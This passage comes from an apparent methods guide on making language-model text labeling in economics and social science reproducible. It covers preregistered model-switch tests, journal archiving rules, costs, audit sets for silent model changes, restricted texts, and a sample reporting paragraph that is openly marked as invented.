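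A test of this idea in June 2026 used two tasks with known true values, 20 models from four providers and 11 ways to set up the analysis. The protocol would have stopped a false result on one model from carrying over to the next in 74% of cases on one task and 73% on the other. In a preregistered trial with a newly released model, false results from six of seven set-ups failed to carry over. With only seven set-ups, the 95% interval for that success rate runs from 42% to almost 100%.

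About a quarter of the false results remained after the change of model, as one would expect if models share some of their mistakes. The protocol does not protect against a bias that all models have. It also takes time, and the next model may be worse at the task. A researcher with a hand-coded sample can check for that and correct the estimate, but should preregister the correction too.

### What journals require

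The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* (February 2026 version) does not mention language models, but its general rules cover most of what a labeling study should archive. Authors must provide every program that turned the raw data into analysis data, even if they can't share the raw data. In a labeling study, these programs include the script that sent the prompts. Authors should also deposit the analysis data unless others can fully reproduce them from accessible data with reasonable time and resources. Labels from a commercial model usually can't be reproduced this way, so the package should include the label file.

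The policy also requires a README that explains how to run the package. It must list the software, the hardware and the expected running time, and the data statement must give the cost of accessing the data. A researcher can add the price of a labeling run there, so that a replicator knows whether to expect a bill of $50 or $5,000.

The Econometric Society's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* require a package to produce all tables, figures and numbers in the text, including those in the appendices. An author who reports five runs in an appendix therefore needs to archive all five sets of labels, not only the combined one. The data editor of Economic Inquiry tells authors to upload an archive even when confidential or proprietary data cannot be included.

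Enforcement was still largely untested on language models in December 2024. The economics journals for which Vilhuber worked had collected more than 1,700 replication packages by then, and almost none used a language model. Many packages also lack a main script that runs all the others in order, which would make any rerun easier. Of 8,280 packages from about 20 leading economics journals, only 31% had one.

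In political science, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera treat the American Political Science Association's transparency standards as a minimum, and note that existing rules at top journals have not eliminated gaps in reporting. Camuffo and colleagues want management journals to have authors confirm in the submission letter or the methods section that they followed the checklist. In finance, Kim warns that single-run measures, which are common in the field, can produce unstable coefficients and spurious significance.

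### Cost, retired models and restricted texts

Repeated runs can be expensive. For a simple category label, Camuffo and colleagues suggest at least three prompts with ten draws each, or 30 labels per text. They prefer three to five prompts, 20 draws and two models, which makes 120 to 200 labels per text and up to two million for 10,000 sentences. Vilhuber notes that repeated runs over a dataset can cost thousands of dollars, which may leave replication to well-funded groups. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera find open-weight models affordable, with a rented GPU costing about $0.50 to $1.50 per hour.

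Most studies don't need the full number of draws for every text. Three to five runs are often enough, and a small pilot can show whether a study needs more. Camuffo and colleagues allow a single final draw at temperature zero after a test at a temperature of about 1. But that test measures agreement among labels drawn at the higher temperature, which may be much less consistent than the labels used in the regression. The article should report agreement under the settings that produced the final labels.

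The responses are rarely hard to store. At 500 bytes each, one run over the 23 million sentences in Yuan's filings takes up about 12 gigabytes. Models are much larger. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters and needs about 470 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and Vilhuber thinks the tools for preserving anything above 200 gigabytes are underdeveloped. Hugging Face, the website where most researchers download open models, doesn't formally guarantee that it will keep them. Academic archives such as Zenodo and Dataverse do commit to preservation, but general-purpose archives tend to have storage limits that are too low for large models.

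Researchers can't archive a copy of a commercial model, but while it is still available they can check it for silent changes. They can do this with what Camuffo and colleagues call an audit set, a fixed group of texts that they relabel whenever the version or settings change. The set needs to be large enough to catch small changes. If an update changes 2% of labels, a set of 50 texts has a 64% chance of containing at least one changed label, and a set of 150 has a 95% chance. If labels also vary between ordinary runs, researchers have to compare the number of changed labels with the number that usually change from run to run.

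Once the model is no longer available, the hand-coded sample becomes the most valuable part of the archive, because another researcher can label the texts with any later model and use the same hand-coded labels to correct the new estimate. The two corrected estimates remain comparable even if the models disagree about many sentences.

Copyright and privacy can prevent researchers from sharing the texts. Company filings are public, but news articles often belong to a publisher, and interviews may identify the people in them. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI*, Ferrara (2026) tells researchers to establish at the outset whether they may send the data to a model at all. Running a model on their own computer lets researchers avoid passing texts to an outside company, but it doesn't give them the right to publish those texts.

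In such cases, a researcher can usually still deposit the labels with a document number and the position of each sentence, so that someone with access to the texts can match each label to its sentence. Raw responses need more care because a model that explains its label may quote the text. The researcher may have to remove those explanations from the public version.

The American Economic Association allows exceptions for confidential and copyrighted data, but authors must explain why they need one, publish the code and say where the data came from. They must also keep the data for at least five years and give reasonable help to replicators. An offer to share data "upon request" is generally not acceptable if the authors decide who gets access. They may be able to give the data editor a private copy instead.

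### A sample reporting paragraph

The following paragraph reports a study of whether the tone of forward-looking sentences predicts next year's earnings, measured as a percentage of assets. The study, the model and all numbers are invented.

> We measured tone in the filings of 2,000 companies. A fixed classifier selected 114,000 forward-looking sentences, and Model A (version 2026-09-01) labeled each one positive, neutral or negative. We used the provider's own service, with reasoning set to low; the model has no temperature setting. We made five runs on different days between October 5 and 23, 2026, with ten sentences per request in random order. We had preregistered the prompt, the number of runs and the use of average scores. Pairs of runs agreed on 96% of sentences (Fleiss' kappa 0.93). The coefficient on tone was 5.7, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.3 in the five runs, with a standard error of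 1.5 in each, and 6.1 with the averaged scores. Trained coders who could not see the model's labels coded all 5,700 selected sentences from 100 randomly chosen companies. Corrected with their labels, the coefficient is 5.2, with a standard error of 2.7 and a 95% interval from −0.1 to 10.5. We will count a single new run of the same version as a successful replication if its coefficient is between 5.3 and 6.7. The archive contains the prompts we tried, all raw responses with time stamps, the hand-coded labels and the code.

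The corrected coefficient should be the main result, even though it is less impressive. Without correction, tone appears to predict earnings with a t-statistic of about 4. After correction, the interval just includes zero, because hand-coding only 100 companies leaves considerable uncertainty about the model's persistent errors. We could not have seen this uncertainty by comparing the five runs, since their coefficients have a standard deviation of only 0.22.

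The replication range comes from the prediction interval for five runs, which extends about three standard deviations on either side of the mean of 6.0. It applies to one new run, so a replicator who averages several runs would need a different range.

The correction covers only the tone labels, not the classifier's selection of sentences. If the language model had also selected the sentences, the coders would have had to read the complete MD&As of the 100 companies to find the forward-looking sentences the model missed. At an average of 329 sentences per MD&A, they would have read about 32,900 sentences instead of 5,700.
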